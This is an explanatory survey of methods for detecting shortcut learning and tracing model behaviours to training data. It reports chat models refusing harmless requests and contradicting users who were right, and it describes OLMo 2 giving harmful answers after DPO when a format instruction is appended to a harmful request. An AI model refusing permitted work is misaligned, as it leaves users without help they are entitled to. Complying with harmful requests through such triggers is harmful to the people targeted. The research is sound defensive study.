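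In one of their worked examples, an edit removes the listed negation words but leaves the sentence negative. The first sentence says that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, and the second says that neither may, because no one knows the style. The edit replaces "neither" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown". The two sentences still contradict each other, and the code counts the negation as removed because "cannot" isn't on its list. The test therefore measures how far the model depends on the listed words, not on negation in general. The same edit also removed three other patterns from the final list. When patterns occur together, the method removes them together, so the measured change is an upper limit on what each contributes.

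In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label. As a further control, the researchers applied the method to film reviews, where the model has to judge whether a review is positive. The statistics picked out words such as "excellent" and "stupid", but edits that removed these words while preserving the sentiment changed BERT's output by only 0.3 points on one dataset and 0.7 on another. The researchers had expected this, because such words express the sentiment the model should detect.

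The results on toxic comments show that a person still has to judge what the method finds. Removing words for religions, ethnic groups or sexual orientations lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 points, which is a serious fault in a model that moderates discussions of those subjects. The method also listed insults such as "idiot", and removing them caused the largest drop, 67 points, but insults are a large part of what makes a comment toxic. As with birds and habitats, whether a feature is spurious depends on what the model is for, so we can't determine it from the statistics or the edits.

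The method also can't detect a shortcut that nobody can write as a line of code, such as a topic or writing style.

### Searching for prompts that go wrong

Comparing subgroups and editing inputs both require the tester to suspect a particular feature first. With a chat model, a tester often knows what sort of misbehaviour to look for, such as refusing harmless requests, but not which prompts cause it. Murray and colleagues built a search tool, SURF, for this situation. It needs only a written description of the failure and the ability to send prompts to the model, so it works on commercial models whose data and parameters are secret.

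SURF searches over attributes of prompts, which are short descriptions such as "the query is in Russian" or "the query restricts the response to yes or no". The researchers had a language model extract these from the prompts in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data. One round of the search then goes as follows:

1. Draw up to five attributes at random and have a language model write a prompt that fits all of them. Do this about 360 times.
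2. Send each prompt to the model under test.
3. Have a judge, Claude Opus 4.5, score each response from 0 to 100 for how badly it fits the described failure.
4. Add the results to a buffer that keeps only the highest-scoring prompts found so far.
5. Reweight the attributes by how often they appear in the buffer and start again.

The weight of an attribute $a$ is the sum of the scores of all prompts in the buffer that have it:

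$$w(a) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}} s_j \cdot \mathbf{1}[a \in A_j]$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the buffer, $s_j$ is the score of prompt $j$, $A_j$ is the set of attributes used to write it, and the last factor is 1 if $a$ is among them and 0 otherwise. Suppose one attribute appears in two prompts that scored 91 and 73, and another appears only in a prompt that scored 31. Their weights are 164 and 31, so the next round draws the first attribute about five times as often. In the first round the buffer is empty and all attributes are equally likely.

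A score above 70 is meant to indicate a failure that any user would find unwarranted. In the search for responses that wrongly contradict the user, one scored 91 after the user asked whether the model remembered Article 33 of China's Veterans' Law and the model called it a fabricated jailbreak attempt. A more guarded reply, which raised doubts about the sources in a request on Soviet educational pamphlets, scored 31. The judge also had instructions to prefer realistic prompts, since developers learn little from a model's answer to nonsense.

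Scores usually stopped rising after 5 to 15 rounds. Each run tends to settle on its own cluster of attributes, so the researchers did about 15 runs in parallel and collected the best results from all of them.

### What the search found in models of late 2025

Some of the odd behaviours are easy to recognise as habits applied in the wrong context. GPT-5.1 replied with a Python program to a few lines about what to do in different weather, such as taking a walk if it is sunny. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to help write an ordinary website function, citing security, apparently because the request mentioned vouchers and invoices. When a user wrote that they had accidentally locked their son in his room, Claude Opus 4.5 treated the message as a riddle.

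Murray and colleagues searched seven models for five kinds of failure: unneeded code, cold analysis where the user was in distress or needed something else, unneeded mathematics, contradicting a user who was right, and refusing a harmless request. For each combination they took the 75 top finds and counted how many really were failures:

| Failure | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
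|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 100% | 100% | 1% | 100% | 13% | 100% | 97% |
| Analysis | 12% | 91% | 39% | 63% | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Contradiction | 52% | 39% | 9% | 23% | 12% | 13% | 85% |
| Code | 28% | 15% | 32% | 0% | 12% | 4% | 47% |
| Maths | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 8% | 24% | 13% |

The 100% for GPT-5.1 means that the search could fill its whole list with unwarranted refusals after steering thousands of attempts towards them. These percentages don't measure behaviour in ordinary use, where GPT-5.1 might still refuse very few of the harmless requests people send.

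A low figure is also hard to interpret. The researchers leave open whether the models rarely misuse mathematics or the search was bad at finding cases. All the attributes came from Tülu 3's data, so the pool could be missing a trigger specific to another company's data. Claude Opus 4.5 was both the judge and one of the models tested, so its own figures may be biased. Ravuru and Srivastava used models from two companies to write and check their edits to avoid this kind of bias.

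The failures did not depend much on the prompts' exact wording. For nine of the searches, the researchers took the top 45 prompts, rephrased each one in 20 ways and sampled 100 responses to every version. Except in the mathematics search, the failures generally recurred in tens of percent of responses, and rephrasing lowered the rate only slightly.

Context made more difference. The tests sent bare prompts, but the chat products put a long system prompt, containing the developer's standing instructions, before the user's message. When the researchers added Anthropic's published system prompts for the Claude models, failures became much rarer but did not disappear. In a separate experiment with Tülu 3, which tended to deny true statements about inventions, putting example exchanges before the question reduced the denials, even when the examples showed the same bad behaviour. Testers should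 therefore use bare prompts to find out whether a model has learned a shortcut, but include the product's usual context when measuring how often users will encounter it.

### Sums that Claude Haiku denies

The search also uncovered a failure in simple arithmetic. Asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. It denied most of the sums in a grid of small additions, with exceptions where the two numbers were equal or the first was twice the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same error, but less consistently.

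The many wordings of 2+5=7 that the researchers tried on Haiku work as a set of counterfactual edits, because the arithmetic never changes:

| Wording | Share of answers that said no |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is 2.0+5=7? | 100% |
| Is 2+5=7? (just checking) | 85% |
| Is two+5=7? | 65% |
| Is 2+5.0=7? | 5% |
| Is it the case that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is (2+5)=7? | 0% |
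| Is two+five=seven? | 0% |

This list contains a counterexample to each plausible guess about the trigger. The question form alone can't be the trigger, because "Is it the case that" is safe. A longer introduction doesn't reliably prevent the behaviour either, because "Is it correct that" still triggers it. A decimal point after the 5 changes the result, but one after the 2 does not. The explanation probably lies in Anthropic's training data, which the researchers did not use. They used a companion tool called TURF to trace Tülu 3's failures to training examples.

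### Screening a dataset before training

A developer who has the data can check it for potential shortcuts before training a model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit called G-AUDIT, which ranks a dataset's recorded attributes by how likely a model is to use them as shortcuts. To be risky, an attribute must be informative about the label (utility), and a model must be able to infer it from the input (detectability).

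Utility is the mutual information between the attribute $A$ and the label $Y$:

$$I(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before the attribute is known, and $H(Y \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. In the Waterbirds training set, the uncertainty about the type of bird is 0.78 bits. Knowing whether the background is land or water reduces it to 0.24 bits, so the background's utility is 0.54 bits, more than two thirds of the original uncertainty. (G-AUDIT also corrects for chance agreement, so its scores are on a slightly different scale.) This step requires only the labels and the records, with no training.

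To measure detectability, the auditors train a separate model to predict the attribute from the input, then calculate how much its predictions reveal about the true values. They divide the dataset into parts and predict each part with a model that did not train on it, so every example counts towards the score.

A network trained to name the background of a Waterbirds picture could predict "water" from the duck, and it would usually be right even if the background were invisible. To prevent this, the auditors train a separate predictor on the examples of each label. Among pictures of waterbirds only, the bird no longer indicates the background. They do this where the label causes the appearance of the input, as a disease does. Where the input determines the label, the same step could create a false association, so they leave it out.

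Drenkow and colleagues applied the audit to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, with the task of telling malignant ones from benign ones:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
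| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three riskiest attributes have nothing to do with the patient. The size of an image, for example, probably indicates which camera or clinic it came from, and clinics differ in how many malignant cases they see. The auditors had scaled all the images to the same size before the test, but their model could still recover the original dimensions, so traces of the camera must have remained in the picture itself. A check of only the usual attributes, such as age, sex and skin colour, would have missed all three.

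Skin colour shows why the audit needs both scores. A model can detect it fairly well, but it doesn't predict malignancy in this dataset, so using it as a shortcut wouldn't improve the model's predictions. The model can still be less accurate for skin colours that are rare in the data, even if it doesn't use skin colour to make its predictions.

To measure how much a utility of 0.05 matters, the researchers inserted an artificial mark that any network can detect and varied how closely it matched the diagnosis. They trained a model on each version and tested it on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong diagnosis. When the mark had the same utility as the real attributes, the model's AUC fell by about 0.2, a large part of the gap between a good classifier and guessing. This is roughly a worst case, because the mark was perfectly detectable and the test completely reversed the correlation.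 In a new clinic, the correlation would more likely be weaker than reversed.

Attributes can also stand in for one another. In hospital notes that the researchers audited for stigmatising language, the medical specialty predicted the label better than the patient's race or sex did in two of three tasks. But obstetrics and gynaecology had only female patients, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. A model that used the specialty could therefore treat patients differently by race or sex without detecting either.

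An earlier version of the method, *Data AUDIT* (2023), supports the claim that such scores predict how models behave. In tests with hundreds of trained models, it reliably identified almost invisible artefacts that biased the models.

The audit has to run only once for each dataset and task, whereas a developer has to test each new model. However, the audit doesn't distinguish shortcuts from legitimate clues. The attribute that really determines the diagnosis would score high on both measures, so the researchers still need a medical expert to review the list. Like subgroup testing, the audit also misses any attribute that nobody recorded.

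### When nobody has recorded the attributes

Text for training a chat model rarely comes with the kind of records a hospital keeps, but software can propose attributes to check. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first half of UNMASK, without a model to test, on RewardBench2, which pairs prompts with preferred and rejected responses. In the safety section, a pattern that matches apologetic refusals predicted the preference with an odds ratio of 161 and no exceptions. In another section, length and formatting were associated with rejected responses. In the section on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate attributes survived. The researchers note that this could mean either that the data are clean or that code can't capture what is wrong with them.

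*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents a toolkit that requires no coding. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to things a person can name, such as a tone or a topic. An analyst can describe each document by its active features, then compare two collections to see which features are more common in one of them.

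The toolkit then describes the differences as hypotheses. In a comparison of several models' answers, its leading hypothesis about Grok 4, a 2025 model, was that the model anticipates the user's needs and possible ambiguities, or offers to refine its answer. Someone needs to check these hypotheses. For instance, when the toolkit compared answers to a deployment prompt with answers to an evaluation prompt, it listed incomplete code or solutions as a distinguishing feature of both.

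Murray and colleagues regard this work as a complement to their own. That work involves searching data for correlations to predict a model's quirks, while they start from the quirks and look for the correlations behind them. Prediction is useful to a developer who has not trained the model yet, but the results for BERT and RoBERTa showed that the same correlation in the data can mislead one model and leave another unaffected.

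### Heatmaps as detectors

Other methods look for shortcuts by identifying which parts of an input the model used. For a picture, they usually produce a heatmap that colours each region by how much it contributed to the output. In principle, a person can find a shortcut this way without suspecting it beforehand, because they might notice a strange region in the heatmap.

The best-known success is the study by Lapuschkin and colleagues that gave Clever Hans predictors their name. They examined an image classifier that recognised horses well in a standard collection of photographs. In many of the horse pictures, its heatmaps highlighted a photographer's tag in the corner rather than the horse. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. In counterfactual edits, the classifier no longer recognised the horse when the researchers removed the tag, and it called a car a horse when they pasted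 the tag onto a picture of one.

Inspecting thousands of heatmaps one by one is impractical, so the same researchers grouped the heatmaps by similarity and looked at a few from each group. For horses, this separated pictures in which the classifier relied on the horse and rider from those in which it relied on the tag or on the fences of a riding course. An unusual group may mean that the model has a second way of reaching the same answer.

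The tag was an easy target in some respects, because it was visible and compact, and anyone who saw the highlighted corner could tell that it had nothing to do with horses. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) tested harder cases in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added artefacts to training images, such as a tag or a blurred background, and checked that the resulting models relied on them. They then tested whether explanation methods would alert a user who did not know what the artefact was. Besides heatmaps, they tried methods that measure a model's sensitivity to a concept chosen by the user, and methods that rank training examples by their influence on an output.

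None of the three kinds was effective when the user didn't know about the artefact beforehand, and they did especially badly with artefacts that are hard to see, such as the blur. Heatmaps can be expected to have this problem, because they show which parts of an image influenced the model's output but not which feature of those parts mattered. If the blur covers the whole background, a highlighted background could equally mean that the model is using the scenery. Heatmap methods also sometimes pointed to an artefact in models that did not rely on it, so a highlighted artefact doesn't prove that the model uses it.

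The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. The heatmap only gave Lapuschkin and colleagues the idea that the tag mattered, and they proved it by pasting the tag into images. A heatmap used this way can be wrong fairly often and still be useful, as long as it sometimes suggests a feature nobody had thought of.

More recent work has tried to compensate for unreliable detectors by combining several. *ShortKit-ML* does this for medical images, using detectors that examine embeddings (the lists of numbers a network uses to represent each image) rather than draw heatmaps. On artificial data with no shortcut, three of the 12 detectors still reported one. Requiring at least seven to agree produced no false alarms, but would have missed a weak shortcut, which only five detected. Seven or eight detected a moderate one.

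An embedding test also doesn't show whether the model uses the information it represents. In one set of chest X-rays, the embeddings separated men from women almost completely. In G-AUDIT's terms, this shows that sex is detectable but doesn't measure its utility. To learn whether a diagnosis depends on sex, a tester still has to compare patients within each sex or change the feature and see whether the output changes.

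## Tracing a behaviour to the training examples that taught it

Data attribution is the search for the training examples behind a behaviour. The methods below are ordered roughly from least to most compute. The least demanding need only the training data, others also need the model's parameters, and the most demanding require training hundreds or even hundreds of thousands of new models.

### Searching for a word

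Murray and colleagues noticed that Tülu 3 refused to answer ordinary questions about the iPhone 13. They searched its fine-tuning data for "iPhone 13" and found several examples in which the response declined to give technical details of the phone. The model should have learned to refuse requests for confidential information, but it learned to refuse questions about the iPhone 13 instead. A lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the refusals, since the phone came out in 2021 and the underlying Llama model has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023.

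A keyword search takes very little effort and works when the prompt or the response contains a name or a rare word, such as the "goblins" that OpenAI's models overused. Searching for a common word returns too many examples to be useful, and if the trigger is a tone or a format, there may be no word to search for.

### Matching descriptions of prompts and responses

Murray and colleagues built TURF for such cases. It searches descriptions of the training examples instead of their wording. It needs the training data, a failing prompt with its response, and a language model to write the descriptions, but not the parameters of the model under investigation.

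The preparation takes the most computation. A language model writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every response, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "provides code examples". Tülu 3 has 940,000 prompts, so the prompts alone require 9.4 million descriptions. TURF then groups the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters by meaning, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as the same feature. The researchers had first tried comparing whole prompts, but this mixed up a prompt's topic with its phrasing.

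In one of the failures they traced, Tülu 3 answered a question about language with code when the question used elaborate words. TURF handles a case like this in four steps:

1. It identifies what is wrong with the response, which the researchers call the crux. One language model describes the response without knowing what the failure is, and another picks the descriptions most responsible for it. (A single model that knew the failure tended to write useless descriptions such as "didn't follow instructions".) Here the crux was that the response provided extensive code examples.
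2. It retrieves the 1,000 descriptions of training responses that are closest in meaning to the crux.
3. It looks up the prompts that go with those responses and counts how often each cluster of prompt descriptions appears among them.
4. It assigns each description of the failing prompt to its nearest cluster and picks the one with the highest count. Here that was "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary", with 831 of 1,000.

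By TURF's count, most code-heavy responses in the data answered formally worded prompts. The model had to learn the reverse link, from formal wording to code, which could still be weak if most formal prompts got ordinary prose. "Elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those occurrences are in a single coding dataset, so prompts with this word usually did call for code. TURF's count also doesn't adjust for how common a feature is overall. A description that fits nearly every prompt would score high for any behaviour, so it helps to check how often the supposed trigger appears elsewhere in the data.

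A low count can be just as informative. Tülu 3 sometimes claims that Ai2, its own maker, also made other companies' models. TURF traced this to prompts that ask who created an AI model, with a count of only 212. But the dataset has just 220 prompts that teach the model its identity, about one in 4,300, so the search found nearly all of them. These few prompts were enough for the model to apply "made by Ai2" to models in general.

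Attribution can also find examples that are simply bad. Tülu 3 sometimes answers a plain question with a short story, and its training data contain many such answers. In one example, a parent asks how to get a child interested in reading, and the response begins with the title "Alex's Literary Adventure". Nobody meant to teach anything with these examples, so a developer loses little by deleting them.

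Murray and colleagues applied TURF only to supervised fine-tuning data. That was enough to trace habits that the model learned from this data and kept through later training, but tracing habits learned in preference training requires a method that can compare pairs of responses.

### Comparing directions inside the model

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, traced such a habit using a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Their method needs the preference data and the model's parameters from before preference training. They applied it to OLMo 2, another open model from Ai2, whose DPO data consist of 378,341 pairs. The developers collected responses from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. For each pair, they used the best response as the accepted one and a random other response as the rejected one.

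Let $\bar a(p, r)$ be the average activation at one layer of the model while it reads prompt $p$ and response $r$. For a training pair with accepted response $r^+$ and rejected response $r^-$, the method computes the difference

$$v_d = \bar a(p_d, r^+) - \bar a(p_d, r^-)$$

It does the same for the behaviour. If the model answered a prompt with $r_0$ before DPO and with $r_1$ afterwards, the change is

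$$v_{\text{behaviour}} = \bar a(p, r_1) - \bar a(p, r_0)$$

All of these activations come from the model before DPO. A training pair's score is the cosine of the angle between the two differences, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Since DPO makes accepted responses more likely, the pairs with high scores probably taught the behaviour. This method assumes that high-level behaviours correspond approximately to directions in the activations. Earlier research supports this assumption, but it may not hold for every behaviour.

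The same comparison can uncover behaviours nobody was looking for. Xiao and Aranguri took random samples of users' prompts and training pairs, scored every prompt against every pair and grouped the ones with similar scores. A person then read the groups. In one, the model had learned to bold titles, and in another, to give longer replies to greetings. A third contained harmful requests that the model had refused before DPO and answered afterwards.

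Some of these requests ended with a harmless instruction about format, such as "no more than 50 words". On 120 such prompts, the trained model gave harmful responses 7.6% of the time. It rarely did so without the instruction, and the model before DPO almost never did so either way. That model was the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. In the 32-billion-parameter version, the rate with the instruction was 25%. Standard safety tests could easily miss this because they usually present harmful requests without such instructions.

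In the highest-scoring pairs, the user made a harmful request, and the accepted response complied while the rejected one refused. These pairs are not always obvious mistakes. In one, the user asks for a medieval British insult for someone called Tobi, and many people would prefer the accepted response, which calls him dumber than a turnip, to a refusal.

To rank the whole dataset, the researchers wanted a vector that represented this particular behaviour. They tested 8,000 harmful prompts and kept the 150 that produced a harmful response only after DPO and only with the added instruction. They averaged the 150 differences to get this probing vector. When they added it to the pre-DPO model's activations, harmful responses to prompts with the instruction rose from 0% to 29%, with little effect on prompts without it. The vector therefore represented this behaviour rather than harmfulness in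 general.

They then removed the top-ranked pairs, or switched which response was marked as better, and repeated the DPO training. For comparison they ranked the pairs in two other ways. LESS, a gradient-based method, compares how a training pair and an example of the behaviour would each change the parameters. The other ranking came from a language model that judged how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses after retraining, against 7.63% with the original data:

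| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Switch 3,000 | Switch 12,000 | Switch 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Toxicity judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |
| Probing vector | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |

With 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, the probing vector gave the best results. Removing those pairs cut harmful responses by 63%, and switching them cut harmful responses by 78%. With only 3,000 pairs removed, the probing vector did worse than both alternatives. Removing 12,000 pairs with LESS reduced harmful responses almost as much as removing 30,000 with the probing vector.

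The random rows show how much of the effect does not depend on attribution. Removing random pairs left the rate between 6.7% and 8.2%, so a one-point difference between two methods may just be variation between training runs. Switching 30,000 random pairs lowered the rate to 5.0%, so a good part of the improvement from switching did not depend on choosing the right pairs. Switching pairs, unlike removing them, also lowered accuracy on school maths problems, from 72.5% to about 68% however the researchers chose the pairs.

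The probing vector was by far the cheapest way to rank the dataset. It took 12 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, and cost about $30. LESS took 128 hours and cost $320, and the toxicity judge cost $500. These prices don't include building the vector, which involved 3.2 million responses. Two models each gave 100 responses to each of 8,000 prompts with the instruction and another 100 without it. LESS started from the same 150 prompts, but the judge didn't need them.

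Rankings can also help identify where bad data came from. Xiao and Aranguri counted how many of the accepted responses in the top 3,000 pairs each of the 20 source models had written, then removed every pair involving the four most over-represented models. When they ranked the pairs with a variant of the method that scores each pair by its closest match among the 150 differences, this removal cut the harmful rate to 1.2%, the lowest in the study. The four models had written the accepted responses in nearly a quarter of the dataset, but removing their pairs did not reduce accuracy on the maths problems.

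So far this is evidence about one behaviour in one family of models. The researchers also used the grouping step on the newer OLMo 3 and found that DPO had raised the rate of harmful responses to certain role-play requests from 39% to 70%, but they did not retrain that model on changed data.

### Estimating the effect of leaving out one example

TURF and the probing vector both look for training examples that resemble the behaviour. An example can resemble a behaviour without having much effect on it, or affect it without resembling it. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask instead how a prediction would change if the training set had lacked a given example. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without it, but doing this for every example is far too slow. Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the answer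 from the trained model:

$$\text{change in test loss} \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $z$ is the training example, $z_{\text{test}}$ the test example, and $n$ the number of training examples. The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ describes how the loss on $z$ responds to a small change in each parameter. If the gradients for the two examples point in similar directions, training on $z$ also lowers the loss on $z_{\text{test}}$, so leaving out $z$ raises it. The Hessian $H$ describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves. It is in the formula because changing the parameters to fit one example can raise the loss on the others. In directions where the curvature is low, that increase is small, so a single example can have a large effect.

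The method needs the training data and the parameters, but no retraining. For a network with a million parameters, $H$ has a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang calculated the result without writing $H$ out. They checked the estimates on a simple classifier of handwritten digits by removing the 500 most influential examples one at a time and retraining each time. The predicted changes closely matched the actual ones.

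They also found influential examples that a similarity search would have misjudged. In a classifier trained to tell 1s from 7s, some training pictures of a 7 made it less likely to recognise a particular test picture as a 7, because the model treated the two as very different. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applies the method to language tasks. A positive score means that removing the training example would lower the model's confidence in its answer, and a negative score means that removal would raise it.

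Influence functions have two weaknesses for tracing a shortcut. The first is that their derivation assumes training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, which isn't true of deep networks. Koh and Liang report that the estimates are still useful for deep networks, but the derivation no longer guarantees their accuracy. The second is that the formula describes a very small change, such as removing one example, whereas a shortcut usually comes from hundreds or thousands of examples together. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, point out that removing a large group can move the parameters so far that the estimate becomes inaccurate. They added a further term to the formula, which improved the estimates for linear models.

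### Learning the effect from many retrained models

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, took the expensive route and retrained. They chose random halves of a training set, trained a model on each half, and recorded how well each model did on a given test picture. From these records they learned to predict the result for any other subset $S'$. The predictor, called a datamodel, is just a sum:

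$$\hat f(S') = w_0 + \sum_{i \in S'} w_i$$

Each training example $i$ has a weight $w_i$, which counts only if the example is in the subset. The weights are used to predict the margin, which is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. If the margin is below zero, the model gets the picture wrong. Including a training example with a weight of −0.02 lowers the predicted margin by 0.02.

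It is surprising that a simple sum works, because training a deep network is much more complicated than that. On new random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures, the predicted and actual results had a correlation above 0.99. The predictions were still accurate, though less so, when the researchers removed chosen pictures. For half of the test pictures, they could make the model wrong by removing fewer than 200 training pictures chosen for that picture (0.4% of the data).

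Estimating the datamodels involved training 300,000 models. Each took 17 seconds on one graphics processor, and the same models were used for every test picture, so the work would take about a week on a machine with eight processors. Nobody could repeat this for a large language model, because a single training run can take weeks. A datamodel also describes what a training procedure tends to produce from the data, not any one trained model, which may differ because of its random starting point.

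### Removing the examples that hurt the worst group

Most people who trace a shortcut want to know which examples cause a whole group of errors. In *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) adapted datamodels to find these examples. Their method changes the data but not the training procedure. It needs the training data, the means to retrain the model, and group labels for a small validation set, but not for the much larger training set.

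It would be too expensive to train hundreds of thousands of models, so they estimated the weights with TRAK, a gradient-based approximation that uses about 100 models. They then averaged the weights of each training example over the validation examples in each group, which gives the effect $w_i(g)$ of example $i$ on group $g$. The last step combines these into one score:

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\, w_i(g)}{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}}$$

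Here $\ell_g$ is the ordinary model's average loss on group $g$, so groups with higher loss get more weight. If two groups have losses of 1.2 and 0.2, they get 73% and 27% of the weight. A training example that lowers the margin in the first group by 0.02 and raises it in the second by 0.03 scores about −0.007. D3M removes every example with a negative score, then trains a new model on the rest.

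Jain and colleagues tested this on portraits of celebrities, where the task was to tell young people from old and the spurious feature was gender. The training set had 40,000 portraits of young women and old men and 10,000 of old women and young men. To balance the groups by discarding data, one would have to remove 30,000 portraits. D3M removed about 10,000 (the paper also gives a ratio of 2.4, which would make it 12,500), and worst-group accuracy rose from 56.7% to 75.6%. The table compares worst-group accuracy on four tasks, including the blond-hair and Waterbirds tasks and MNLI, where negation words are the spurious feature:

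| Method | Group labels needed | Age | Blond hair | Waterbirds | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| Auto-D3M | none | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| D3M | validation set | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| Discarding data until groups are equal | both sets | 68.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 67.8 |
| Sampling all groups equally often | both sets | 75.6 | 88.4 | 81.2 | 68.4 |
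| Training on the worst group's loss | both sets | 74.8 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 77.7 |

D3M did better than discarding data on all four tasks, although the margin was small on blond hair and Waterbirds. It did slightly worse in two cases than training on the worst group's loss, but that method needs group labels for every training example. The NeurIPS 2024 version of *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, by Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, also reports that accuracy averaged equally over the groups rose on every task, for instance from 83.4% to 91.5% on Waterbirds. But on the age task this average rose by only 3 points while the worst group gained 19, so the other three groups together lost accuracy.

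Auto-D3M works when nobody has labelled any groups. It looks for validation examples whose predictions depend on a different part of the training data from the rest, and treats them as a group. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it separated pictures of tench, a kind of fish, by whether they included a person. Among red wolves, accuracy was lowest for those with red coats. Removing training data based on the automatically found groups raised accuracy on them from 23% to 39%, while using groups assigned by a person raised it to 52%. A method without labels still needs some supervision. On MNLI, the researchers had to look through the candidate groupings to find the one that captured negation.

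The portraits that D3M removed had recognisable features in common. Low scores were especially common among people labelled young with grey hair and people labelled old with bushy eyebrows, and many of these portraits had wrong labels, such as platinum blond hair recorded as grey. Jain and colleagues then removed every portrait in the five worst categories, regardless of its score. Worst-group accuracy rose to 68.4%, a gain about 60% as large as D3M's. Human-readable descriptions therefore account for a good part of the shortcut, but not all of it.

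### From association to cause

A high attribution score shows that an example accompanies the behaviour, resembles it, or should affect it according to some approximation. Testing whether the examples produced the behaviour requires retraining the model with them removed or changed, which is called a data ablation. Removing 12,000 of LESS's top-ranked pairs reduced harmful responses to 3.1%, but with 30,000 removed they were back at 5.8%, so LESS's scores did not reliably predict the effect of removal.

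Murray and colleagues used an ablation to test whether the training data had taught Tülu 3 to write "I hope it is correct". More than 100,000 examples in the data contain the correlation between two-part problems and this phrase, which appeared in 93% of the answers to those problems. The model could still have picked up the phrase in pretraining, which would have made the correlation a coincidence. A model trained on data without the phrase never used it, and when the researchers mixed examples with and without the phrase, the model's use of it varied with the mix. They ran a similar ablation on the examples that had led Tülu 3 to deny true statements about inventions.

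An ablation needs a control that removes the same number of random examples, because any change in the data can shift a behaviour somewhat. Even with this control, a negative result doesn't rule out the removed examples as a cause. If two datasets teach the same behaviour, the model may keep it after either one is removed, and only removing both would show that they caused it.

Full retraining is often too expensive, and the best substitute is to repeat only part of it. A developer who has saved copies of the model between training stages can test them to find the stage where the behaviour first appears, then repeat only that stage. Xiao and Aranguri did this by rerunning DPO from the supervised fine-tuned model. Another option is to retrain a smaller model on the same data. Murray and colleagues found the same habits in versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The smallest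 had learned them most consistently, so a habit may be weaker in a large model than in a small one.

A developer who can't retrain the model can still test what the attribution predicts. One of Tülu 3's maths datasets has far more prompts than the others written in LaTeX, a notation for formulas, and most of its answers use a Python tool called SymPy. If the model had learned this link, adding LaTeX to a problem should make it use SymPy more. Murray and colleagues added LaTeX without changing the maths, and use of SymPy rose by 50%. Accuracy fell because Tülu 3 can't run the tool and often made up wrong results.

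A model that never trained on the suspected data can serve as a control. Tülu 3's training data include tasks with headings such as "Context:" that ask for a one-word answer. When researchers rewrote 1,500 logic questions in that style, Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2, a model from another developer, hardly changed, so the style alone didn't make the questions harder. Such a result makes it more likely that the suspected examples are responsible, but other examples with the same feature could have taught the same behaviour. The developer should therefore record the cause as probable until someone has retrained the model without the suspected examples and tested it again.

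## Repairing the data by removing, rebalancing, adding and rewriting examples

A developer who has traced a shortcut to the training examples that produced it can delete those examples, change their weight in training, add others that contradict them, or rewrite them. The choice depends mostly on whether the developer knows which feature is spurious, whether anyone has labelled that feature in the training data, and how many counterexamples the data contain.

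### Balancing the groups

A model can lower its loss on Waterbirds by using the background, because the background predicts the label. If every group had the same number of pictures, the background would not predict the label. Subsampling balances the groups by discarding examples at random from the larger ones until every group is the size of the smallest. Reweighting keeps all the examples but draws from every group equally often during training.

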